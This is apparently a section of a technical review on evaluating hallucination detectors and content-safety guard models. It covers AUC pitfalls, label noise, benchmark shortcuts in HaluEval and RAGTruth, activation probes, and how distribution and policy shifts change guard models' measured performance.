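Researchers often remove texts whose labels are doubtful. Ferrao and colleagues removed 11.4% of their raw annotations, mainly because annotators had flagged the prompts as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, or had preferred not to label them. The collection was already made up of difficult prompts, so those that remained were the ones an annotator was willing to judge.

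Removing texts that annotators disagree about can raise the AUC without any change to the classifier. In the seven-text example from the section on the AUC, the harmful texts scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the harmless ones scored 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the AUC was 0.75. Suppose the annotators disagreed about the harmless text at 0.8 and the harmful one at 0.4, and the researchers dropped both. Every remaining harmful text now scores above every remaining harmless one, so the AUC is 1. Texts that confuse people often confuse classifiers too, so removing them takes out a disproportionate share of the classifier's errors.

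Removing answers can also make the labels look more reliable. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* started with 2,000 TruthfulQA answers. The judge rechecked each answer it had labeled a hallucination, and the 147 that got a different verdict were discarded, leaving 1,853. Its agreement with human labels on the remaining answers was 95.3%. If human labels had contradicted the judge on all 147, agreement on the full set would have been 88%.

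Excluding doubtful cases makes sense because unreliable labels pull the AUC toward 0.5 and can hide real differences between classifiers. But a deployed classifier also has to score doubtful cases like the novelist's question. Reporting one AUC for the clear cases and another for the full set, with the number of disputed texts, would show an operator how much of a high score depends on excluding those texts.

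## Shortcuts in hallucination benchmarks, and what remains without them

Even if every label in a benchmark is right, a detector can score well by using a shortcut, a clue to the label other than the property it is meant to find. In the ROUGE-labelled data, the labelling method made answer length a shortcut. Shortcuts can also come from how researchers write, choose or combine the answers.

Researchers can test for a shortcut with a control baseline, a simple classifier that lacks the information needed to detect a hallucination. For example, judging whether a summary is faithful requires the source document, so a classifier given only the summary should have an AUC of about 0.5. If its AUC is 0.8, the summaries contain a clue to the labels, and a detector given both texts may rely on the same clue. Other controls use only the question, the length of the answer or the type of task.

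A control that scores above 0.5 doesn't always mean the benchmark is flawed. Long answers contain more claims than short ones, so they have more chances to be wrong in production too. A clue like length is a problem only if it predicts errors less well, or not at all, in real traffic. A detector that does no better than the control may also be using different information, so removing the clue and rerunning the detector is more informative than comparing their scores.

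### False answers written to order

The way HaluEval, a popular hallucination benchmark, was built invites shortcuts. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took questions with known answers and had ChatGPT write two plausible false answers to each, using two styles of instruction. ChatGPT then picked the more convincing one. One example in the instructions is a question about which highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. The same process produced 10,000 false texts each for question answering, dialogue and summarization.

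In the question-answering part, ChatGPT wrote all the false answers, while the right ones came from an existing dataset. A detector can therefore do well by recognizing ChatGPT's phrasing. Length may help too, because the instructions allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, a large difference when the right answer is a single word, such as "Conservative".

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) compared detectors on HaluEval and on sets of natural hallucinations, which models produced while trying to answer normally. The detectors included Mistral-7B, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples from each benchmark, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model that acted as a judge without any examples.

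| Detector (AUC) | HaluEval | RAGTruth, questions only | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

The judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so its AUCs aren't strictly comparable with the fine-tuned model's. But the small fine-tuned model's lead over the judge is much larger on HaluEval (0.18) than on the natural hallucinations (0.05 and 0.01). The small model has probably learned how HaluEval's false answers are written rather than how to check an answer against a source. When Chen and colleagues plotted the texts by similarity, HaluEval's false answers were separate from the correct ones, while natural hallucinations were mixed in with correct answers.

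Detectors that read activations show a similar gap. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), such detectors reached an AUC of about 1.0 on HaluEval but at most 0.84 on RAGTruth.

### The PARALLAX comparison

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu try to measure how much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from such flaws, using 22 methods, 12 language models and six test sets. They argue that four of the test sets (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of legal questions) put a prewritten answer in the model's input instead of letting the model write its own. A probe trained on the resulting activations may learn features of the prewritten text instead of signs that the model is unsure.

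Their control measures how much the words in the answer overlap with those in the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model's activations. The table compares it with four of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B, the only model on which the researchers ran all 22.

| Method (AUC) | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
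| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| Contrastive direction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.44 | – | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The contrastive method averages the difference in activations between right and wrong answers to the same questions, then scores a text by how closely its activations point in that direction. SAPLMA, from 2023, is a linear probe on the activations of the last token at one layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT is a linear probe on the changes in activations between four of the model's upper layers. Both probes learn from labelled examples.

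On HaluEval, the control beats DRIFT without access to the model. When the researchers had the model write its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is the study's most persuasive result, because the method stayed the same while the model's own answers replaced the ready-made ones.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat RAGTruth and HaluBench as the two fair tests, on the grounds that models wrote those answers freely. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT reach about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and average 0.88 across the 12 models. On RAGTruth, they report that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, which is no better than guessing. They conclude that flaws in the benchmarks explain much of the field's apparent progress.

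### Problems with the control and with HaluBench

The control has access to the reference answers, so it can detect the property it is supposed to miss. If the correct answers in HaluEval are also the reference answers, they match perfectly and the false ones do not, so a score of 0.98 shows little about the clues available to a detector without the references. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluEval as putting both answers in the prompt, which would give the detector the reference answer too. But in the standard test that Li, Cheng and colleagues describe, the model is given one answer per question, chosen at random. A classifier given only that answer would have been a better control.

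HaluBench also differs from its description in *PARALLAX*. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues built it from six sources (*Lynx*, 2024). About 10,000 of its roughly 15,000 items come from HaluEval. Another 4,000 come from four sets of questions on finance, medicine and general reading. Half of these 4,000 keep the original correct answer, and in the other half GPT-4o altered the answer slightly to contradict the passage. Only the 900 items from RAGTruth contain natural hallucinations. A random sample of 500 items would include about 335 from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu give no weight in their conclusions.

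So the AUC of 0.91 on HaluBench isn't good evidence of how well the probes would do without shortcuts. Two other results in *PARALLAX* fit the idea that the probes found an easy clue. The best method on HaluBench did about as well with 20 training examples as with the full set, and DRIFT scored 0.90 with both a 3.8-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter one. Neither result is conclusive, because checking an answer against a short passage may not require a large model. The probes also beat the text-similarity control by 0.14, and GPT-4o judged 86.5% of HaluBench items correctly without training examples. This shows that a model can find altered answers by reading the text, and the probes may pick up some of the same information.

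Some of the study's numbers are also inconsistent. Its results table lists 0.39 for one method on RAGTruth and 0.78 for another, both outside the stated range. DRIFT's AUC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results but 0.89 in a later table of checks.

The RAGTruth results also come from only about 100 test answers, 31 of them hallucinated, so the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.06. A detector with a true AUC of 0.60 could easily score 0.50. The models were compressed to four bits per parameter to save memory, but this probably isn't why the RAGTruth scores are low, since the same compressed model scored 0.91 on HaluBench.

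### Pooling several tasks

RAGTruth avoids HaluEval's main flaw because its hallucinations are natural and people labelled them. It contains 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers from six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2 (*LUMINA*, 2025). Its three tasks are answering questions from MS MARCO, summarizing news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, and turning Yelp data into prose (*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, 2026). The annotators separated conflicts with the source from unsupported additions, and obvious cases from subtle ones.

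Models hallucinate much more on some of these tasks than on others, which creates a shortcut if researchers calculate a single AUC over the answers from all the tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks with 100 answers each. On task A, 80 answers are hallucinated, and on task B, 10 are. A detector that only recognizes the task gives every answer to task A a score of 1 and every answer to task B a score of 0. The 90 hallucinated answers and 110 correct ones form 9,900 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer.

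| Hallucinated answer from | Correct answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | Task B | 80 × 90 = 7,200 | 1 |
| Task A | Task A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | ½ |
| Task B | Task B | 10 × 90 = 900 | ½ |
| Task B | Task A | 10 × 20 = 200 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is (7,200 + 800 + 450)/9,900, or 0.85. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. Three-quarters of the pairs compare answers from different tasks, so the pooled AUC depends little on performance within a task. If the detector also ranked the answers within each task perfectly, its pooled AUC would rise only to 0.98.

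*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found this effect on RAGTruth when examining ReDeEP, a detector that estimates how much a model draws on the retrieved text and how much on its stored knowledge. The table gives ReDeEP's results on answers by Llama-2-7B. The share of hallucinated answers is inferred from the published precision of detectors that flagged every answer, which equals that share.

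| Task | Share hallucinated | ReDeEP's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Data to text | 82% | 0.40 |
| Question answering | 35% | 0.64 |
| Summarization | 34% | 0.58 |
| All three pooled | 50% | 0.73 |

The pooled AUC is higher than the AUC on any single task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a control that flags every data-to-text answer and no others. It scored 0.71, close to ReDeEP's 0.73 and slightly above SAPLMA's 0.70. With 150 answers per task, the shares in the table mean that the control catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct ones, so its AUC is (1 + 0.544 − 0.121)/2, or 0.71.

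A detector can learn by accident to recognize which task a prompt belongs to. Data-to-text prompts contain structured data in JSON format, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations identified those prompts perfectly.

The AUC within each task measures what the detector adds beyond what the task alone reveals. A pooled AUC could be reasonable for an operator who runs all three tasks in the same proportions and applies one threshold to them, but that operator already knows which task each answer belongs to and, even without a detector, can flag data-to-text answers more readily.

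Dubanowska and colleagues found a weak signal within tasks. Linear probes scored between 0.64 and 0.69 with the best layer for each task, and between 0.56 and 0.60 with the best layer for the pooled data. Probes trained on one task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

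### Why results on RAGTruth disagree

Other studies report much better results on RAGTruth than *PARALLAX* does. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. Jev's AUC was 0.79 when it was asked in general terms whether something was wrong, and 0.88 when it was asked about faithfulness. Li, Fang and colleagues included RAGTruth in OpenHalDet, with new answers from the models they tested.

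| Study | Detector | Labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | 22 methods (stated range) | Human | 0.43–0.57 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Linear probe, each task separately | Human | 0.64–0.69 |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | SAPLMA, four models | GPT-4o-mini | 0.70–0.78 |
| *Just Ask Jev* | Jev, two questions | LLM judge | 0.79, 0.88 |
| *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* | Activation classifiers, seven models | Human | 0.81–0.84 |
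| Chen and colleagues | Judge and fine-tuned model, questions only | Human | 0.83, 0.87 |

Pooling may explain some of these differences. The activation classifiers in the fifth row were tested on pooled answers from all three tasks and six models, so they could have scored higher by detecting which task or model an answer came from. The same may be true of OpenHalDet's results. *PARALLAX* describes its RAGTruth data as news and questions, which suggests that it left out the data-to-text task and with it the largest clue.

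However, Chen and colleagues used only the question-answering task, so differences between tasks cannot explain their AUCs of 0.83 and 0.87. Their detectors compared the answer directly with the source passage. That is a more natural way to check faithfulness than looking for signs of uncertainty in activations, because those signs can be absent even when the answer includes a claim that the passage doesn't contain.

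The question about faithfulness was the prompt of the judge that made the labels, so Jev's higher score may come partly from sharing that judge's definition. The judge also made mistakes, such as accepting an answer that added "which killed 224 people", a figure that was not in the source.

The low scores in *PARALLAX* may come from training its probes on only about 400 RAGTruth answers, when the full training set has 15,090. They may also come from a mismatch between answers and labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the tested model as answering freely, but RAGTruth's human labels are for answers written by six older models. If the researchers applied those labels to new answers, every detector would score about 0.5. The paper doesn't make clear whether they did.

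Together, the studies show that an LLM judge can find many of RAGTruth's hallucinations without relying on a shortcut. The evidence for activation probes is weaker because their best results come from pooled data.

### Invented names and dates in long answers

The best evidence for probes comes from a different kind of hallucination, invented entities in long answers. Obeso and colleagues extended LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual detail, with about ten times as many prompts on topics such as biographies and court cases. They counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, found it to be false or could not confirm it.

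Unlike the linear probe described earlier, this one scores each token i separately. It reads the token's activations h_i 95% of the way through the network's layers and outputs a probability:

p_i = σ(w·h_i + b)

The probe learns the constant b along with the weights w, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because an error is often concentrated in one place. For example, only the last digits may be wrong in "born in 2002". A second version, the LoRA probe, also adds a small number of trainable weights to the language model itself, so that its activations contain more information about errors.

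The researchers compared the probes with semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Two answers usually count as the same if each implies the other, whatever their wording. Suppose ten sampled answers give the year of a court ruling, six as 2014, three as 2013 and one as 2015. The entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.90, compared with 0 for full agreement. The method suits short answers with one claim. Two long answers to the same question can cover different facts without either being wrong, so the researchers had to adapt the method for long text.

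| Test set (AUC, Llama-3.3-70B) | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, mathematical reasoning | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These probes can't use HaluEval's shortcut, because the same model wrote the real and the invented entities, often in the same answer. They could still use other shortcuts, such as entity type. If models invent citations more often than they invent countries, a probe will get an AUC above 0.5 just by recognizing citations. A control classifier given only each entity's type would measure this effect.

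The training data included answers to LongFact and TriviaQA questions, but nothing from HealthBench or MATH. The MATH result is interesting because solutions contain few names or dates to invent. But a solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, which tends to rise with the number of tokens. If wrong solutions are longer than correct ones, length alone would account for some of the AUC on MATH.

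The probes also worked on text by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and tested it on the answers of the other four. The AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUC on its own model's answers. So the probes can't depend mainly on the writing model's internal uncertainty, which they can't access when another model wrote the text. They may use the reading model's knowledge of the facts, and larger models did make better detectors. But this test doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a clue in the text, such as the type of entity, would also transfer between models.

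Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Those trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of the specialized probes on short answers, while those trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, even with more training data. Short trivia questions are much cheaper to label, but a high AUC on them is a poor predictor of performance on long answers.

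These results look far better than the near-random transfer that Dubanowska and colleagues report, but the two teams were detecting different things. Obeso and colleagues looked for fabrications such as invented court cases, which a well-informed model may fail to recognize wherever they appear. Dubanowska and colleagues looked for sentences that go beyond a particular document, which can only be judged against that document and may be perfectly true. Obeso and colleagues also had about 25,000 training samples with labels for individual tokens, so their probes could be trained on exactly where the errors are.

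The labels behind these AUCs are uncertain. To check them, the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If it made random mistakes at those rates on the real test set, a perfect detector would score only about 0.82, according to the label-noise formula in the previous section, but the LoRA probe scored 0.90. Either the labels are more accurate on real answers than on planted errors, or the probe, which was trained on labels from the same process, has learned some of the labeller's mistakes. A person who checked 50 of the real labels agreed with 84% of them, which does not settle which explanation is right.

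Even if its score is taken at face value, a classifier with an AUC of 0.90 misses many errors. At a 10% false-positive rate, the LoRA probe found 72% of the invented entities in LongFact answers. Obeso and colleagues also had models stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. When this reduced hallucinations substantially, it also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the method too unreliable for production.

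### The same detectors across many tasks

Most detector papers use only a few datasets, so a good result may depend on the choice of task. OpenHalDet covers a much wider range. The tested models also write their own answers, so detectors can't use authorship to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones, as they can in HaluEval. The table shows results for four of its detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B. MIND is a classifier that learns from activations without human labels.

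| Task (AUC) | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Summarization | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Tool use | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
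| Multilingual questions | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

With the same language model, SAPLMA's AUC ranges from 0.67 on summaries to 0.93 on tool use. A company that needs a detector for summaries would learn little from a result on tool use or trivia.

Which detector does better also depends on the language model. On RAGTruth, the detectors PRISM and MIND scored 0.80 and 0.65 with Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.69 and 0.84 with Qwen3-14B. Access to a model's activations raised the best scores, but did not reliably improve the average. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors with access to activations averaged 0.659 over all tasks, compared with 0.661 for detectors that saw only the text and 0.665 for those that used word probabilities.

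Semantic entropy averages 0.63 on question answering in OpenHalDet, much lower than the 0.91 that Obeso and colleagues reported on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B. The OpenHalDet average covers eight datasets, including multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage. For those tasks, disagreement between answers may be a poorer sign of error than it is for trivia. Li, Fang and colleagues also sampled only five answers to each question, which gives a coarse measure of how much the answers vary in meaning.

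OpenHalDet doesn't remove every shortcut. SAPLMA and several other detectors are trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest, so they can use features specific to that dataset. In *PARALLAX*, a DRIFT probe trained on one test set usually scored near 0.5 on another. Training on some of OpenHalDet's datasets and testing on the others would show whether its best detectors have the same weakness.

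### What a better benchmark needs

Chen and colleagues propose seven properties for a hallucination benchmark. The hallucinations should be natural, people should verify the test labels, and the source texts should be long. The training labels should contain realistic errors, because companies rarely have perfect labels. The benchmark should cover contradictions and unsupported additions, and include several language models and subject areas. None of the 23 existing benchmarks they examined had all seven properties.

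Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts, and 35% of the answers are unfaithful. The texts average 9,300 characters, about seven times as long as those in RAGTruth's question-answering task, and the longest is 94,000. Three models wrote the answers, and up to six people labelled each sentence. An answer counts as unfaithful if at least one of its sentences is unsupported.

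Detection is harder on longer texts. The F1 of the fine-tuned Mistral-7B fell from 0.73 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.50 on texts over 5,000, while the judge's fell from 0.71 to 0.62. F1 depends on prevalence, so part of the decline could reflect a difference in the share of unfaithful answers between short and long texts. Still, a detector tested only on short passages needs testing on long ones before it is used to check long contracts.

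The best AUC on TRIVIA+ was 0.795, for SelfCheckGPT using samples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the shortfall from 1 comes from the difficulty of labelling, since agreement between annotators was only κ = 0.46 and a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. LLM labels can also be misleading, as a judge given a few examples scored an F1 of 0.93 against an LLM's labels but 0.69 against the human labels.

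The seven properties do not include a control baseline, and natural hallucinations with human labels aren't enough to prevent shortcuts. RAGTruth has both, yet a classifier that only recognizes one task gets a pooled AUC of 0.71. TRIVIA+ combines questions from five datasets with answers from three models, so it could have a similar problem if the share of unfaithful answers varies between datasets or models. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple classifiers based on features of the dataset, and testing it on a dataset that wasn't used for training or tuning. For TRIVIA+, a first check would be a control that uses only the question's source dataset and the model that answered it.

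## How harm benchmarks differ from the text classifiers meet in use

A harm classifier that does well on a benchmark without using shortcuts can still fail in production, because real traffic differs from the test set. Three kinds of difference matter, and each affects the AUC differently.

### Three kinds of shift

A *prevalence shift* changes how common harmful texts are, but not what the harmful and harmless texts are like. It changes precision but not recall, the false-positive rate or the AUC.

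A *text shift* is a change in what the harmful or harmless texts are like, such as their topics, languages, lengths or formats. It can move the AUC to any value. Suppose a classifier has learned to give high scores to texts with violent words. Its AUC will be close to 1 on a test set of bomb requests and cooking questions. If the harmless texts in production are about crime novels and the harmful ones are polite requests for help with fraud, its AUC there could be close to 0.

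A *policy shift* changes which texts count as harmful, so the old AUC no longer applies even though the texts and their scores stay the same. In the seven-text example from the section on the AUC, the harmful texts scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the harmless ones scored 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the AUC was 0.75. If a new policy allows the text that scored 0.9, the two remaining harmful texts outscore a harmless one in 5 of 10 pairs, and the AUC drops to 0.5.

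Companies often revise their policies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test of new guard models on a moderation dataset the company released in 2022. OpenAI had to adapt one of its policies for the test to account for later changes.

An operator can correct for a prevalence shift with Bayes' rule, given an estimate of the new prevalence. After a policy shift, people can relabel the old test set under the new rules and recompute the AUC from the old scores. A text shift is harder to correct for, because no calculation on the old texts shows how the classifier will score new kinds of text.

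### The mix of harmless text

If the kinds of text stay the same and only their proportions change, the new AUC is easy to calculate. Let w_k be the share of harmless texts that are of kind k, and A_k the AUC when the harmless texts are all of that kind. A randomly drawn harmless text is of kind k with probability w_k, so

AUC = Σ w_k A_k

Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.99 against ordinary harmless text and 0.75 against hard negatives, such as defensive security questions. If hard negatives make up 10% of the harmless texts, its overall AUC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.966. If they make up half, it is 0.87. A benchmark's designer can therefore give this classifier any AUC between 0.75 and 0.99 by changing the share of hard negatives.

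The mix of texts affects false alarms much more than the AUC. The next table assumes that scores for harmful, ordinary and hard texts each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the threshold catches half of the harmful texts.

| Hard negatives among harmless texts | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.988 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.966 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 0.870 | 8.5% |

Raising the share of hard negatives (harmless text that resembles harmful text) from 1% to 10% lowers the AUC by only 0.02 but makes false alarms about eight times as common. At 10%, hard negatives cause 97% of the false alarms. A company that launches a product for security researchers could see this increase in false alarms without changing its classifier.

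Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real guard models in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They ran each guard on 100 harmful prompts, 100 ordinary harmless prompts, and 100 harmless prompts that earlier researchers had selected because they look harmful.

| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged | Hard harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
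| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |

WildGuard's flag rate is 87 points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones on ordinary traffic, but only 22 points higher on hard traffic. For Llama Guard 3, the differences are 80 and 71 points. By this measure, WildGuard is slightly better on ordinary traffic and Llama Guard 3 is far better on hard traffic. The two are equal when hard prompts make up about an eighth of the harmless traffic. The exact break-even point is uncertain because, with 100 prompts per group, WildGuard's 7-point lead on ordinary traffic could be due to chance. Llama Guard 3's 49-point lead on hard traffic is much too large for that. The hard prompts are a worst case, and few operators would see only hard prompts.

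Hu found the same pattern in general-purpose models. Even those that were fairly balanced between misses and false alarms wrongly flagged more of XSTest's harmless look-alikes than of the harmless texts in the ToxiChat dialogue set.

### What current benchmarks contain

These results show that the source of a benchmark's harmless text matters as much as its size. Three large comparisons of guard models take their harmless text from very different sources.

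| Comparison | Texts | Guards | Main source of harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domyn | 79,331 | 14 | Fragments of web text |
| Artificial Analysis | 7,232 | Commercial and open guards | Real chatbot prompts |
| GuardSet-X | Over 100,000 | 19 | Text by language models |

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a comparison by researchers at the company Domyn, combines four public datasets and keeps only content about eight kinds of harm, such as violence, threats and self-harm. Of the 79,331 texts, 43,393 are unsafe and 35,938 (45.3%) are safe. All the safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings from web pages. The benchmark therefore has no harmless chatbot requests, and its false-positive rates are weak evidence of how often a guard would interrupt ordinary users. All the texts are in English.

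RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the texts, and its labels come from another classifier, which scored each fragment for several kinds of toxicity. Harsh and colleagues labeled a fragment unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. They also tried other cutoffs, which in effect tested policy shift. The table gives the results for Qwen Guard, with false-positive rates calculated from the published recall and precision.

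| Cutoff for "unsafe" | Share of texts that are unsafe | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71% | 25% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84% | 46% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 24.5% | 92% | 59% | 34% |

Qwen Guard flagged the same two-thirds of the texts in every row. Under the narrow definition of harm, it caught nearly all the harmful texts, but most of its flags were wrong. Under the broad definition, nearly all its flags were right. Harsh and colleagues justify the 0.5 cutoff by saying that F1 peaks there, but the five guards with the highest overall recall all have a higher F1 at 0.4.

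Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. Qwen Guard comes first with 84%, but it also flags 46% of the safe texts. A program that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.71, which is higher than the F1 of eight of the 14 guards. Qwen Guard can also label a text "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe, and Harsh and colleagues counted those texts as flagged. Counting them as safe would lower its recall to 47% and its rank to tenth, but would also cut its false-positive rate to about 7%. That setting would be more usable for most chatbots.

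The guards' recall also varied by source of harmful text. The five guards with the highest overall recall each caught at least 99% of the 103 HarmBench prompts, so that set doesn't help distinguish them. Of the 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, Qwen Guard caught 55% and the other four guards caught all. The two sets make up only 0.3% of the benchmark, so Qwen Guard's misses on StrongREJECT hardly affect its overall recall.

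Artificial Analysis has the most realistic harmless text of the three, because ToxicChat contains real prompts that people typed into a chatbot. However, it scored single prompts with the model's answer left blank, so its results don't cover harmful answers or harm that emerges over several messages. The firm calls the comparison exploratory and says future benchmarks should cover conversations and tool calls, among other things. Some guards also had to apply a policy they were not designed for. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, received a single guideline broader than the four categories Google advertises for it. The comparison was a partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models it includes, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

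GuardSet-X, originally named *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers the widest range of subjects. It draws on more than 150 policy documents from eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, computer code, cybersecurity and general regulation. GPT-4o helped extract over 1,000 specific rules from these documents. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that break each rule. For each unsafe text, a model wrote a safe one on the same topic with the intent reversed. The texts include statements, requests and conversations.

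The matched pairs prevent a classifier from getting a good score by recognizing the topic. But they also make almost all the harmless texts hard negatives, whereas most real users ask about recipes, homework and spreadsheets. And since language models wrote all the texts, these may lack the typing errors, missing context and odd phrasing of real prompts.

The F1 scores vary enormously between domains.

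| Guard (F1) | Social media messages | EU privacy law (GDPR) | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 50 | 64 | 65 | 51 | 88 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61 | 33 | 50 | 14 | 82 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62 | 6 | 59 | 39 | 84 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71 | 78 | 90 | 64 | 85 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Newer versions of Llama Guard are better on social media and much worse on privacy law, so an operator who upgraded because of a better average could lose most of the detection it needed. A low score can reflect a difference in policy rather than poor classification. Azure Content Safety, for example, would score zero on finance if Microsoft never intended it to detect money laundering or insider trading. It may still be useless to a bank, even if it scores well elsewhere. Hu found a similar but smaller effect in several dedicated guards, which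 missed more harmful items outside the categories they were documented to cover.

Kang and colleagues report no AUCs, partly because many commercial guards don't provide scores.

When developers publish AUCs, the scores also depend on the test set. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model has an AUC of 0.940 on ToxicChat, 0.895 on BeaverTails and 0.979 on answers to XSTest prompts. The 2-billion-parameter version scores 0.865, 0.873 and 0.974 on the same sets. The larger model therefore scores lowest on BeaverTails and the smaller one on ToxicChat.

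The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of guard. In *RealGuard* (2026), seven guard configurations classified answers from two datasets, with F1 scores from 88.5 to 93.7 on answers to XSTest prompts and from 63.4 to 70.9 on SafeRLHF. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 70.9 on SafeRLHF in its strict setting and 63.4 in its loose setting, but the loose setting was slightly better on XSTest. Neither setting is right in general, because the two datasets have different thresholds for labeling an answer unsafe.

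None of these comparisons tests guards on prompts that come with retrieved documents, as prompts do in many business products. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often guards' verdicts changed when such documents were added to their input. Verdicts on prompts changed in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the guard, and verdicts on answers changed in 5% to 15%. Most of the changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate for prompts. The small gpt-oss model was the second most robust guard for prompts but the least robust for answers, so robustness on one task didn't imply robustness on the other. A company that checks retrieved documents along with the prompt should therefore test its guard on the two together.

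### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers can estimate the effect of a text shift without production data by testing a classifier on a dataset from a source it hasn't seen. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Of these, 47% are malicious, which includes harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secret information. The harmless prompts include emails from the energy company Enron and several collections of ordinary instructions.

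The classifiers were linear probes on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin tested them in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin shuffled all the prompts together, split them into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained on all datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Fomin had merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, so there were 17 rounds.

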